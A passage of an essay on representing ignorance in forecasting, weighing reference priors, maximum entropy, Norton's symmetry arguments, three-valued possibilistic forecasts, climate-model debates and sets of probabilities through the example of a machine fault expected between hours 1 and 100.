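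A defender can reply that the prior was meant only as a neutral starting point for a particular experiment. That is a reasonable role in statistics, but it does not help someone who must forecast before anyone has planned an experiment, or who wants a probability that expresses what they currently know about the coin.

The statistician José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979. A reference prior is the prior under which data from many repetitions of an experiment are expected to add the most information about the parameter. For a single continuous parameter in a well-behaved model, this is usually Jeffreys's prior. With several parameters, it can also depend on which one the statistician most wants to learn about. Norton welcomes names such as "reference prior" because he thinks that no prior deserves to be called an ignorance prior, and that a prior can represent at most partial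 ignorance.

### Maximum entropy

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, described the principle of maximum entropy as one step towards removing the arbitrariness of priors. The entropy of a distribution over a finite list is

H = −Σ p log p.

The principle of maximum entropy says to choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that agree with the evidence. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable, so with no evidence the principle gives the same result as indifference. Its advantage is that it can also use partial evidence, such as a known average, without assuming anything further.

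For a continuous parameter, the obvious counterpart of H is −∫ p log p dx, but this integral changes when the forecaster switches from hours to rates. The density that maximises it is flat in whichever parameter the forecaster used. The usual remedy is to measure the density against a reference measure m, which converts between parameters in the same way that a density does:

H = −∫ p log(p/m) dx.

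This expression is invariant. But if the engineers know only the range, the density that maximises it is m, the reference measure they chose, scaled to integrate to 1. Jaynes hoped to derive m from transformation groups, which would still require the engineers to decide which symmetries to accept.

Evidence makes the reference measure matter less. Suppose the engineers learn from a record of similar machines that the expected value of T is 20 hours. The maximum-entropy density is then proportional to the reference measure m multiplied by e^(−λT), with λ chosen to give a mean of 20 hours.

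| Reference measure uniform in | P(fault before hour 10), range only | P(fault before hour 10), average of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| log T | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1/T | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Evidence about one average reduces the gap between the highest and lowest answers from 0.82 to 0.30. The remaining gap comes from the reference measure.

With a finite list, the result depends on which list the forecaster chooses. In a reply to *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader points out that applying maximum entropy to all the possible sequences of N results from a repeated two-way experiment gives each sequence a probability of 1/2^N. The forecaster's probability for the next result then stays at 1/2 however many results come in. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule of succession instead starts with a uniform prior over the possible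 values of the unknown chance, and does update the probability for the next result as results come in.

### When there are too many symmetries

Norton tried to make symmetry arguments as secure as possible by allowing them only when two descriptions differ in nothing but notation and the same exchange of terms turns each into the other. In the puzzle of wine and water, exchanging the two words meets this standard. The exchange makes a ratio below 1 as probable as a ratio above 1, which settles the original question, but it does not single out one density, because a forecaster can choose any shape for ratios from 1 to 2 and use the exchange to work out the rest.

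The engineers can try something similar. The number of faults per hundred hours is 100/T, which also lies between 1 and 100, and dividing 100 by it gives T again. If the two descriptions are symmetrical, exchanging them should leave the prior unchanged. The exchange swaps the times before hour 10 with the times after it, so each side has a probability of one half. The median of T is therefore 10, and the answer for the inspection is 0.5.

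But the number of hours remaining until hour 101, 101 − T, also lies between 1 and 100. If the prior must stay the same when T is exchanged with 101 − T, times before hour 50.5 are as probable as times after it, so the median is 50.5. A uniform prior over hours has this symmetry and gives a probability of 0.09 for the inspection.

The two exchanges together leave almost nothing. Apply the first to T and then the second to the result, which changes T into

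101 − 100/T.

This moves hour 10 to hour 91 and keeps earlier times earlier. If neither exchange affects the prior, a fault before hour 10 must be as probable as a fault before hour 91, so the probability of a fault between those hours is zero. The same step moves hour 91 to about hour 99.9 and hour 1.1 to about hour 10, so the ranges on either side also have zero probability. Repeating it shows that the probability of a fault strictly between hours 1 and 100 is zero. No density can therefore satisfy both symmetries. The only distribution that does assigns probability one half to a fault at exactly hour 1 and one half to a fault at exactly hour 100, which would be a very odd way to express ignorance about T.

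Norton's general proof uses a quantity x about which a forecaster knows only that it lies strictly between 0 and 1. There are many functions that map this interval onto itself and undo themselves when applied twice. One is 1 − x, and another is 1 − √(2x − x²). Call two such functions h₁ and h₂, both falling as x rises, with h₁ always below h₂. If the prior is unchanged when x is exchanged for h₁(x) or for h₂(x), then for any value X

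P(x < X) = P(x > h₁(X)) = P(x > h₂(X)).

The probability between h₁(X) and h₂(X) is therefore zero. With the two functions above and X = 0.2, this rules out values between 0.4 and 0.8. Every point of the interval falls into such a gap for some choice of X, so the density must be zero everywhere, but it must also integrate to 1. The interval does not include 0 or 1, so the probability cannot be placed at the endpoints instead.

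Jaynes had noticed the difficulty himself. In a passage from the 1973 paper that Norton quotes, he says a problem like wine and water may be overdetermined, because so much is unspecified that "the invariance group is too large, and no solution can conform to it." He thought the lack of a method for telling whether a problem is well posed was a major weakness of statistical practice. In his final book (2003), Jaynes instead described "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to define a problem, and asked forecasters to specify which operations turn the problem into an equivalent one. Norton considers this circular, because the only reason to call complete ignorance too vague is that the method cannot handle it.

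Jaynes's later position seems more defensible if we read it as a limit on the method. A set of symmetries can be an honest statement of what someone knows, but then the prior no longer follows from ignorance alone.

A defender could also deny that the engineers' exchanges are real symmetries. Engineers know that a waiting time is not a rate, and they can distinguish the time since startup from the time remaining until hour 101. This reply removes the contradiction, but it also removes the argument for 0.5, which depended on treating waiting times and rates as interchangeable.

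Swanson uses a very strict test of symmetry, in which two statements in a formal logic receive equal probability only if exchanging the symbols in them leaves all of the background information unchanged. For a number known only to lie between 0 and 1, the background includes ordinary arithmetic, in which 0 and 1 have different properties and no two numbers are interchangeable. The principle then places no restriction on the prior. If the unknown is instead a point on a rod whose ends have no distinguishing marks, the principle requires equal probability for mirror-image regions, but not a uniform distribution, because a point in the middle differs from a point near an end. The engineers' range of hours resembles the interval more than the rod, so on this test indifference would be compatible with any prior on T.

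Even this version depends on the description in one respect. Swanson considers a number c that is either 0 or 1, and finds that the principle leaves its probabilities open. If the forecaster adds a symbol d, defined as 1 − c, then c and d become interchangeable and c = 0 has probability 1/2. Swanson replies that adding the definition changes the meaning of c, because nothing in the larger language shows which symbol came first. This keeps the logic consistent, but a forecaster who added d only as a shorter name for 1 − c has still gained a probability for c = 0.

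### Defences that limit the principle

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, defends the principle by its consequences, arguing that someone who does not know what decisions lie ahead should choose degrees of belief that minimize worst-case expected loss. Williamson assumes that fully believing a truth brings no loss, that the loss grows as belief in the truth falls, that it depends only on that belief, and that losses on independent matters add up. These assumptions make the loss proportional to −log B, where B is the degree of belief in what turns out to be true.

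A case with three possible outcomes shows why this favours equal probabilities. If each outcome has probability 1/3, the loss is log 3, about 1.10, whatever happens. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the loss can reach log 4, about 1.39. Making the probabilities unequal always puts some outcome below 1/3, which raises the worst-case loss. Williamson's argument supports a strong version of the principle, under which one should adopt equal probabilities whenever the evidence permits them, even if the evidence is not symmetrical.

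This is a good reason for caution when the list of possibilities is fixed. Williamson restricts the argument to finite lists and notes that using the principle on infinite domains is very controversial. The argument starts from the most detailed possibilities a person can express, so engineers who list intervals of time would still disagree with engineers who list intervals of the fault rate. Williamson also accepts that the principle goes well beyond the evidence, and so prefers to justify it by its practical benefits rather than by the accuracy of the beliefs it produces.

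The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes choosing between descriptions by applying indifference to the quantity that explains the others. On a journey of known length, for example, the car's speed explains how long the journey takes, so speed should have the uniform prior. This reason for preferring one description does not depend on anyone's vocabulary.

To use it, the engineers would need to know how the defect causes the fault. If a countdown timer triggers the fault, the number of hours on the timer is the basic quantity and the answer is 0.09. If a crack grows at a steady speed until a part breaks, T is inversely proportional to that speed, and indifference over the speed gives 0.91. If the speed is in turn proportional to the cube of the stress in the part, indifference over stress gives about 0.68. Each deeper explanation can change the answer, and engineers who know only the range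 of T have no explanation to start from.

Defenders often reply that nobody is ever that ignorant, because real problems come with some knowledge of scale or mechanism. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a draft defence of the classical theory of probability, uses this idea to explain biased coins. It describes a machine that can launch a coin at ten different velocities with either side up, which makes twenty possible tosses. With a symmetrical coin, turning the coin over before the toss reverses the result, so ten tosses give heads and ten give tails. With a coin biased towards heads, at least one velocity gives heads whichever side starts up. The forecaster can then give all twenty tosses equal probability and still find heads more probable than tails.

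The example shows how knowledge of a mechanism can produce unequal probabilities from equal cases. It also assumes that the ten velocities are equally probable. If the machine could launch the coin at any velocity in a range, the forecaster would have to choose between indifference over velocity and indifference over energy, which is proportional to the square of velocity.

For a vigorous toss this choice hardly matters, because a very small change in velocity changes the result. Heads and tails alternate in narrow bands across the range, and any prior that varies smoothly gives the two sets of bands nearly equal probability. The same is true of some forecasts about the faulty machine, such as whether the fault will come in the first 30 seconds of a minute on the machine's clock. The engineers who work in hours, logarithms and rates all give this a probability between 0.500 and 0.503. An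 engineer would need a prior that changed sharply within single minutes to disagree noticeably.

A rule's answer is justified in a case like this, where the reasonable descriptions all lead to nearly the same number. It is also justified when the engineers can defend the extra assumption as a fact about the machine, such as a spread in fault times that grows in proportion to T, or a crack that grows at a speed they know how to estimate. An inspection of the part or a record of similar faults could then show whether the assumption is wrong.

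Neither condition holds for the inspection at hour 10. The engineers can get 0.09, 0.5 or 0.91 by choosing a symmetry, an experiment or a reference measure, and knowing that T lies between 1 and 100 gives them no reason to prefer one of these choices. Norton responds by keeping the symmetries and giving up the assumption that a state of complete ignorance must be a probability distribution.

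## Forecasts that say only certain, possible or impossible

The engineers can still forecast without a prior. They can run their model with every value of T that they have not ruled out and report all the outcomes without weighting them.

### The definition

Let Θ be the set of admissible values of a parameter, and let f(θ) be the outcome that the model yields when the parameter has the value θ. A set-valued forecast is the set of all outcomes that some admissible value yields:

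f(Θ) = {f(θ) : θ in Θ}.

An event is a set of outcomes, such as all those in which the fault comes before the inspection. A three-valued forecast gives each event one of three labels:

- certain, if every admissible value yields an outcome in the event
- impossible, if no admissible value does
- possible, if some admissible values do and others do not.

The three labels exclude one another here, so an event that is certain is not also called possible, as it would be in everyday speech. With T between 1 and 100, a fault before hour 10 is possible, because it happens if T = 5 but not if T = 50. A fault in the first half hour is impossible, and a fault before hour 120 is certain. The labels contain the same information as the set, because an outcome belongs to the set exactly when its occurrence is not impossible.

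In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Logic of Parametric Probability*, Norman (2012) treats parameters similarly and traces the approach to George Boole. The parameters in Norman's models must satisfy constraints, such as lying between 0 and 1, but have no probability distributions.

Such a forecast can be informative even when a parameter is wholly unknown, because the model may give the same outcome for every value. If a backup always takes over within a minute of the fault, an outage of an hour is impossible whatever T is. When the outcomes vary, the labels mainly stop people from claiming too much. In 2015 an auditor told the German government that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros, depending on the scenario. The operators had reserves of 38.3 billion. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) recounts that the economics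 minister took the report to mean that the reserves were sufficient, when the auditor's range implied only that this was possible.

### Why relabelling makes no difference

Suppose a second forecaster describes the same unknown by φ = g(θ), where g is one-to-one. The admissible values of φ are the set g(Θ), and the model, rewritten for φ, first converts φ back into θ and then applies f. The second forecaster's set of outcomes is therefore

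{f(g⁻¹(φ)) : φ in g(Θ)} = {f(θ) : θ in Θ} = f(Θ).

Both forecasters have the same set, so they give every event the same label. For example, some admissible rates are above 0.1 and others are below it, so the engineer who works in rates labels a fault before hour 10 possible, as did the engineer who works in hours.

The proof uses no derivative or measure of length, because each value keeps the same outcome when it is moved. It therefore covers all the cutting, stretching and shuffling in Sassoli de Bianchi's theorem. No probability distribution on an interval stays unchanged under all of these operations.

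The forecast also respects both symmetries that left the engineers without a density. Exchanging T with 100/T turns "before hour 10" into "after hour 10", and both events are possible. Exchanging T with 101 − T turns "before hour 10" into "after hour 91", which is also possible. No contradiction follows, because the labels for separate events do not have to add up to a fixed total.

### What the uniform forecasts agree on

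The labels can be compared with the probabilities that the three engineers obtained from uniform priors.

| Event | Label | Uniform in T | Uniform in log T | Uniform in 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault before hour 0.5 | Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault at exactly hour 10 | Possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault before hour 10 | Possible | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Fault before hour 99 | Possible | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |
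| Fault before hour 120 | Certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every uniform prior gives a certain event probability 1 and an impossible event probability 0. If an event covers some positive length of the range and leaves some uncovered, a suitable choice of parameter can give it any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The uniform forecasts for such an event therefore agree only on the label "possible".

A fault before hour 99 is a harder case, because all three engineers give it a probability of at least 99% and the forecast is still only "possible". A uniform prior on T raised to the 69th power would give it a probability of about one half. Nobody would describe a machine by that quantity, and an engineer may reasonably feel that "possible" understates how likely the fault is. But calling the fault nearly certain means trusting the three familiar descriptions over the unfamiliar one, and the engineers'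 evidence about T gives no reason to do so.

Under all the uniform forecasts, a fault before hour 10 is also less probable than one before hour 20. The labels omit this comparison because both events are "possible".

The match between labels and probabilities fails for an event that covers only a single value. A fault at exactly hour 10 is possible, since T = 10 is admissible, but it has probability 0 under every density. A fault at some time other than hour 10 has probability 1 but is not certain. The fault must come at some exact time, so some event with probability 0 under every density is bound to occur. A fault on an exact whole hour is also possible but has probability 0, because a hundred separate points have a total length of zero. The exception matters little in practice, because a clock reading of 10:00 covers an interval of a minute or a second.

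### Norton's state of ignorance

Norton also arrives at three grades, but by asking how strongly a completely ignorant person should believe each proposition. He assumes only that degrees of belief, which need not be numbers, can be compared and that a proposition never has more support than anything it entails. He then gives two arguments, either of which is enough to single out one state of ignorance.

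One argument merges and splits the alternatives in Keynes's example of a man whose country is unknown. Suppose we assign the same degree of belief, I, to France, Ireland and Great Britain, where I is neither certainty nor complete disbelief. If indifference still holds when Ireland and Great Britain are merged into the British Isles, the British Isles must have the same degree as France, which is I, even though Ireland and Great Britain each have degree I too. Repeating this step on a longer list gives degree I to every combination of alternatives short of the whole list.

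With probabilities, the same steps produce the contradiction that Keynes described. Norton considers this argument the less secure of the two, because a list of two places differs from a list of three, and someone might claim that indifference is appropriate for only one of them.

Norton's other argument swaps each proposition with its negation. He imagines a coded message about land and sea, with a number for each of the 16 propositions that can be built from "land" and "sea" using "and", "or" and "not". There are two code books, and each number stands for a proposition in one book and its negation in the other. Code 6, for example, means "sea" in Book A and "not sea" in Book B. Someone using Book A then learns that Book B is the right one. Norton argues that if this person is completely ignorant, the switch gives them no reason to believe the content of code 6 any more or less than before.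 "Sea" and "not sea" must therefore have equal degrees, and so must every other proposition and its negation, except those that are true or false by logic alone.

It takes one more step to show that all of these degrees are the same. "Sea but not land" entails "sea", and "not sea" entails "land or not sea", which is the negation of "sea but not land". Writing [A] for the degree of belief in A,

[sea but not land] ≤ [sea] = [not sea] ≤ [land or not sea] = [sea but not land].

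The chain starts and ends with the same degree, so all four degrees are equal. Norton extends the argument to any pair of propositions, using "both are true" as an intermediate step when neither entails the other. A probability distribution cannot pass this test when there are three or more exclusive alternatives, because it would have to give each a probability of 1/2, and the total would exceed 1.

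The resulting state has just three values. Logical truths are certain, contradictions receive complete disbelief, and everything else has degree I. Norton exempts logical truths by stipulation, because he is describing someone who lacks evidence about the world but is sure of logic. The engineers' stated range is likewise treated as certain, so "the fault comes before hour 120" counts as settled.

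Norton also argues that I is the same degree for every subject. For this, he must further assume that merely learning that a separate set of outcomes is possible does not change someone's beliefs about the first set. If that is right, an engineer who knows nothing about T or the colour of a book has the same degree of belief in an early fault as in a red cover.

### Whether "possible" has to be a single grade

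The engineers' two symmetries require a fault before hour 10 and a fault before hour 91 to have the same grade, because applying one symmetry after the other turns the first event into the second. This seems strange, since the later deadline allows 81 more hours for a fault. Under a probability distribution, the same requirement meant that a fault between those hours had to have probability zero. But Norton's degrees do not add, so a fault before hour 10, a fault before hour 91 and a fault between those hours can all have degree I.

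Someone who rejects these symmetries can keep a finer ordering. Relabelling the values never changes which events contain which others, so a forecaster could rank "before hour 91" above "before hour 10" in every parameterisation, and leave events unranked when neither contains the other. This ordering is as invariant as the three labels, but it fails Norton's test because it does not treat a proposition and its negation as equally supported. Whether "possible" must be a single grade therefore depends on whether complete ignorance requires that equality.

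A single grade seems right for "sea" and "not sea". It is less obviously right for "before hour 91" and "after hour 91", since the earlier stretch is ten times as long. But that is a reason to grade them differently only if length in hours matters, and the engineers have no evidence that it does. A single grade therefore seems right for complete ignorance, but it describes most real opinions poorly because they rest on some evidence.

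Once there is evidence, forecasters have good reason to divide "possible" into degrees. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who gives even odds for a coin after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives even odds for two obscure teams that have never met. Both give the same probability, but degrees of possibility can show that only the statistician's is based on data. Norton points out that a logic with his single middle grade cannot use the ordinary rule for updating probabilities to revise opinions when evidence arrives.

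### The range and the model

The proof of invariance takes the set of admissible values as given. If the engineers extend the upper limit of T from 100 to 121, a fault before hour 120 changes from certain to possible. For the engineer with a uniform prior over hours, its probability falls only from 1 to 119/120, or about 0.99. Extending the limit to 150 would lower the probability to 0.80, but the label would still be "possible". The three labels don't distinguish a range that extends just past a deadline from one that extends far beyond it.

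If T can be anything from zero to infinity, a fault is possible before hour 0.5, before hour 10 and before hour 120. We can be certain only that the fault will come at some time. Widening a range can turn "certain" or "impossible" into "possible", but never the reverse. A range that is too wide therefore makes a forecast uninformative, while one that is too narrow can produce false certainties. As Betz (2016) notes in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson stresses that where we draw the line between possible and impossible influences a decision as much as which decision rule we choose.

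The choice of parameter can still affect the forecast, because people who think in different quantities may state different sets of possible values. An engineer who thinks in rates might find it natural to say that R lies between 0 and 1 fault per hour. The upper limit corresponds to T = 1, but a rate close to zero means a waiting time of thousands of hours, so a fault before hour 120 would no longer be certain. Invariance guarantees the same forecast only when two descriptions refer to the same set.

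The labels depend just as heavily on the model. So far, T has been the exact hour of the fault. Suppose instead that the fault occurs at random and T is the average waiting time, still between 1 and 100 hours, with the exponential distribution used earlier. Then for every T, it is possible that the fault occurs in the first half hour and possible that the machine is still running at hour 120. The model also gives the probability of a fault in the first half hour, which is about 0.39 if T is 1 and 0.005 if T is 100. A forecaster who reports only "possible" discards this range, even though it is also invariant.

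Norman keeps such ranges by leaving the parameters in the answer as algebraic unknowns. In one of his examples, a creature is a bird with probability x. It can fly with probability y if it is a bird and z if it is not, so the probability that it can fly is

xy + (1 − x)z.

If x, y and z can each be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability. But if x is at least 0.8 and y is at least 0.9, the probability is at least 0.72 whatever z is. Constraints on some parameters can therefore give a useful limit even when another is completely unknown.

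### The shape of the set

With more than one unknown, the forecaster has to decide which combinations of values are admissible. Suppose two stages of a repair take x and y days, each between 0 and 1. If every combination is admissible, the pairs (x, y) form a square. The total time, u = x + y, lies between 0 and 2, and the difference, v = x − y, lies between −1 and 1.

Now suppose a colleague records only those two ranges and treats every combination of u and v as admissible. One such combination is u = 2 and v = 1. Solving for the stages gives

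x = (u + v)/2 = 1.5 and y = (u − v)/2 = 0.5.

A first stage of a day and a half is impossible under the original description but possible under the colleague's. The colleague's ranges for the total and the difference are each correct, but a total of 2 days requires each stage to take a full day, so the difference must then be 0. The possible pairs (u, v) form a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), which fills half of the rectangle that the two ranges allow.

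This does not contradict the proof, which converts the whole set from one description to the other. It does mean that calling several quantities "wholly unknown" does not fully describe them. A forecaster who knows nothing about x or y must still say whether they are linked, for example because the same crew carries out both stages. Allowing every combination is the safe choice, since it can only turn certain or impossible events into possible ones. But the forecaster must first choose which quantities to combine, and the square and the rectangle show that this choice matters.

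The shape of the set also limits how well a few examples can represent it. Germany's federal network regulator based its electricity grid planning on four scenarios, two of them extreme, which were supposed to cover the whole range of developments. Betz objects that a handful of scenarios cannot span a set with many dimensions, and that extreme inputs need not produce extreme outputs. For example, if the strain on a part is x(1 − x), it is zero at all four corners of the square but reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/2, so someone who checked only the corners would wrongly conclude that any strain is impossible.

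### Counting the possibilities

A forecaster who counts model runs and treats the share with an early fault as a probability is using the principle of indifference again. The answer then depends, as before, on whether the engineers space the runs evenly in hours or in rates. The spacing changes how many runs fall in each part of the set of possible outcomes, but not the set itself.

The same mistake occurs in published work. Krey and Clarke examined 162 scenarios for the world's energy supply and concluded that some renewable sources are more likely than others to play an important role. Betz objects that this conclusion treats all the models as equally probable. It also assumes that the scenarios either cover the full range of possibilities or are a random sample from it, and modellers do not choose scenarios in either way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United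 Nations body that assesses climate research, used the same 162 scenarios in a report on renewable energy without drawing this conclusion.

### Showing that something is possible or impossible

The engineers received their range from the machine's designers. Most forecasters have to work out themselves what belongs in the set, and it is harder to show that an event is impossible than to show that it is not. One admissible value that produces a fault before hour 10 is enough to show that such a fault is not impossible. To show that a fault in the first half hour is impossible, the engineers must rule out every value of T below 0.5 and every way the model could be wrong.

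In *What's the worst case?*, Betz (2010) develops a method for such forecasts, which he calls possibilistic predictions. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty. People can predict what will happen in some systems and give reliable probabilities for others. Betz argues that for systems such as the global climate, they often know only what could happen. He thinks forecasters should then distinguish several types of possibility, because the traditional terms lead to a dilemma over what to include.

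Betz counts an outcome as possible if it is consistent with current background knowledge. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* explains how a forecaster can test a proposed outcome against this standard. The forecaster verifies the possibility by showing that the outcome is consistent with what people know, not that it will occur, and falsifies it by showing that the outcome conflicts with that knowledge. Many proposed outcomes have been neither verified nor falsified. The simple definition of a three-valued forecast omits this group, because it assumes that the forecaster has already classified every value as certain, possible or impossible.

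How a forecast treats undecided outcomes makes a large difference to its range. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), Betz contrasts modal verificationism, which admits only outcomes that someone has shown to be possible, with modal falsificationism, which keeps every outcome until someone has shown it to be impossible. He attributes verificationism to the IPCC and considers falsificationism sounder, although it has limitations too. Verificationism can leave out real dangers that nobody has modelled, while falsificationism can fill the range with proposals that nobody has had time to refute.

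The IPCC's 2001 forecast of sea levels shows the danger of counting too few outcomes as possible. Its range came entirely from climate models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, which scientists already knew to be an important cause of rising seas. Betz objects that readers could take anything outside that range to be impossible, when nobody had shown that it was. He does not object to the simulated outcomes themselves. By 2013 the IPCC was also giving upper limits that did not come only from model projections.

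Refuting every proposed way an event could happen may not be enough to show that it is impossible. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating, some people worried that it could create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group replied that no consistent physical theory makes such black holes both stable and able to absorb matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he points out that this reply covers only the theories people have thought of, and another theory could still allow the catastrophe. By this strict standard, very few interesting events count as impossible, and a forecaster who calls an event impossible is assuming that the list of hypotheses is complete.

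A simulation shows that its result is possible, meaning consistent with background knowledge, only if the model, its parameter values and its starting conditions are jointly consistent with that knowledge. Climate and energy models contain simplifications that their makers know to be false, so some of their results could be impossible. In the case of the faulty machine, the engineers' model must describe a way the machine could be for T = 5 to prove that an early fault is possible.

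### The dispute over climate models

Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that philosophers have taken this approach too far. All models simplify, but some are still informative. A model that treats planets as points gets their velocities right even though it gets their densities wrong. Climate models from as early as the 1970s have predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well. Dethier thinks that someone who began with no preference among many values for that relationship should narrow their opinion after seeing the models' results. A forecaster who reports only possibilities leaves out this information and so understates what people know.

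Dethier's strongest example is research into the causes of past warming. Scientists use climate models to work out the pattern that each cause would produce, such as a warmer surface with a cooler upper atmosphere. They then fit these patterns to the observed temperatures to estimate how much of the warming each cause accounts for. If the models showed only what is possible, the patterns would be mere possibilities too, and scientists could conclude only that humans may have contributed to global warming, a far weaker conclusion than the evidence supports.

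The philosopher Joel Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, replies that his argument never depended on models being simplified. He argues that scientists often cannot tell what a model's past successes imply about its uncertain predictions, because the model is their main tool for finding out. Comparing many models does not solve the problem, since they share assumptions and nobody designed the collection to explore the full range of uncertainty.

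Katzav's example is the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Around 2010, the leading models could simulate its collapse this century only if researchers added about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. The models clearly had a serious error that affected their forecasts, but nobody had a well-supported estimate of how large the effect was. He argues that a probability calculated from such models would be unreliable to an unknown degree, and that success in reproducing twentieth-century temperatures would not fix this.

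Both arguments seem right about their own examples. The models can be tested against a long record of global temperature, but for a collapse of the Atlantic currents they failed in a way that nobody could correct for. This supports using possibilities for particular predictions and counts against using them for everything a model produces.

Katzav also disagrees with Betz about which possibilities to take seriously. It is very hard to show that a complicated model is consistent with everything people know, so Katzav requires consistency only with knowledge that approximates the basic way things are. This weaker requirement makes it practical to call a simulated outcome possible, but scientists must judge which parts of their knowledge are basic. Katzav adds that some possibilities can be ranked by how remote they are.

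Even someone who accepts Katzav's argument can use Dethier's further suggestion that reducing a forecast to possibilities might be appropriate only at the end of a calculation. Scientists likewise round measurements at the end, because rounding at every step can produce a large error. Suppose that the machine would overheat if the fault came before hour 10, that its coolant tank would be empty if the fault came after hour 20, and that an explosion requires both overheating and an empty tank. An engineer who recorded only that overheating is possible and that an empty tank is possible could not exclude an explosion. The set of outcomes shows that an explosion is impossible, because no value of T is both below 10 and above 20.

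## Belief functions, possibility functions and sets of probabilities

A fault can be called "possible" whether it hardly ever happens or nearly always does. Forecasters who want to distinguish these cases without choosing a single prior can use sets of probabilities, belief functions or possibility functions. Each of these can represent complete ignorance in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of parameter. Partial knowledge is harder to express without making the forecast depend on that choice again.

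### Sets of probabilities

Suppose again that the fault strikes at random and that T is the average waiting time, which lies between 1 and 100 hours. For a known T, the exponential model gives

P(fault before hour 10 | T) = 1 − e^(−10/T).

This is about 0.095 when T is 100 and 0.99995 when T is 1. A set of probabilities is a collection of probability distributions that together represent one state of opinion. The engineers can include one distribution for each admissible T and report the lowest and highest probabilities as bounds.

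An engineer who works in rates gets the same bounds, because relabelling the machine's possible states does not change the chance of an early fault in any of them. The bounds also hold for every prior on T, because a prior only averages these chances. For example, the 0.60 from Jeffreys's prior lies between them.

Bounds of 0.095 and 0.99995 add little to the word "possible", but the same model can be more informative about other events. The probability that the fault comes between hours 10 and 20 is

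e^(−10/T) − e^(−20/T).

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when T is about 14.4. All the engineers should therefore agree that the probability is at most one quarter, whichever prior they prefer. A three-valued forecast would omit this limit.

The whole set also contains more information than the bounds. Every distribution in the set makes a fault before hour 20 more probable than one before hour 10. An engineer who keeps only the bounds cannot make this comparison, because the range for hour 20, from 0.18 to almost 1, overlaps with the range for hour 10.

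If T is instead the exact hour of the fault, the model does not specify a chance of a fault before hour 10. The engineers could then use the set of all probability distributions on the range from 1 to 100, which gives the probability of a fault before hour 10 a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. This set is vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing within the range. Replacing T with 100/T or with 101 − T turns each distribution into a member of the same set, so the set satisfies both symmetries, which no single density could do.

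### Can a set of probabilities express ignorance?

Norton holds that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, agrees but replies that a set of distributions can. He asks how probable it is that Shakespeare's play *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. Someone who spreads probability evenly over 20,000 possible lengths must answer 1/20,000. They would also give a very low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film. They would be astonished to learn that the film claim was true, but not to learn the play's length, because they had no opinion about it. A single distribution represents both their disbelief and their lack of opinion with a low probability.

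In Benétreau-Dupin's account, which follows the philosopher James Joyce, a person's opinion is like that of a committee. Each member has an ordinary probability distribution, and the committee's opinion is whatever all the members agree on. If they disagree about whether an event is more likely than not, the committee has no opinion on that question.

Benétreau-Dupin quotes an objection from Norton that ignorance means holding none of the possible beliefs, rather than all of them at once. Comparing the set of probabilities to a committee meets this objection reasonably well, because nobody attributes each member's view to the person, and a committee whose members agree on nothing has no view.

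Norton's test of swapping every uncertain proposition with its negation is harder for a set of probabilities to pass. If one probability function in the set gives three exclusive alternatives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, reversing belief and disbelief would give them 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. These add up to 2, so no other function in the set can assign them. Benétreau-Dupin requires only that whenever one function gives an event probability p, some other function in the set gives it 1 − p, and this can be a different function for each event.

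He acknowledges that his weaker condition has an odd result. Two members that give an event probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 satisfy it, while two that give 0.1 and 0.8 do not, although the second pair is much further apart. The condition seems to test whether an opinion favours an event over its negation, rather than how little someone knows.

According to Benétreau-Dupin, the set of all distributions meets Norton's criteria for ignorance but does not allow learning from evidence, because some of its members are so extreme that no realistic amount of evidence would change them much. Statisticians who work with sets therefore prefer narrower ones that represent "near-ignorance". Benétreau-Dupin's example has three exclusive alternatives and three distributions, each of which assigns probability 0.9 to one alternative and 0.05 to each of the others.

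The choice of description can matter again here. Suppose a forecaster builds the set by giving 0.9 to each alternative in turn and splitting the rest equally among the others. If the alternatives are Great Britain, Ireland and France, as in Keynes's example, the probability of France runs from 0.05 to 0.9. If they are only the British Isles and France, it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so the shorter list doubles the lower bound. Benétreau-Dupin notes that sets built from Dirichlet distributions, a standard family for unknown proportions, can avoid this problem, but he accepts that no single near-ignorance set suits every question.

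He uses sets to resist the Doomsday argument, which predicts how many humans will ever live from one person's place in the order of births. In the version he discusses, a person of birth rank r treats every rank up to the total N as equally likely and starts with a prior for N proportional to 1/N. The resulting density for N is r/N², so from almost no evidence the person gets a precise forecast that N will be less than 20r with 95% probability. Replacing the single prior with a set that includes priors favouring ever larger totals removes this upper limit, so the person can no longer predict when humanity will end.

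### Belief and plausibility

Belief functions come from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn (2026) recommends them to policymakers in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He illustrates them by asking how strongly someone should expect a star from a six-sided die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

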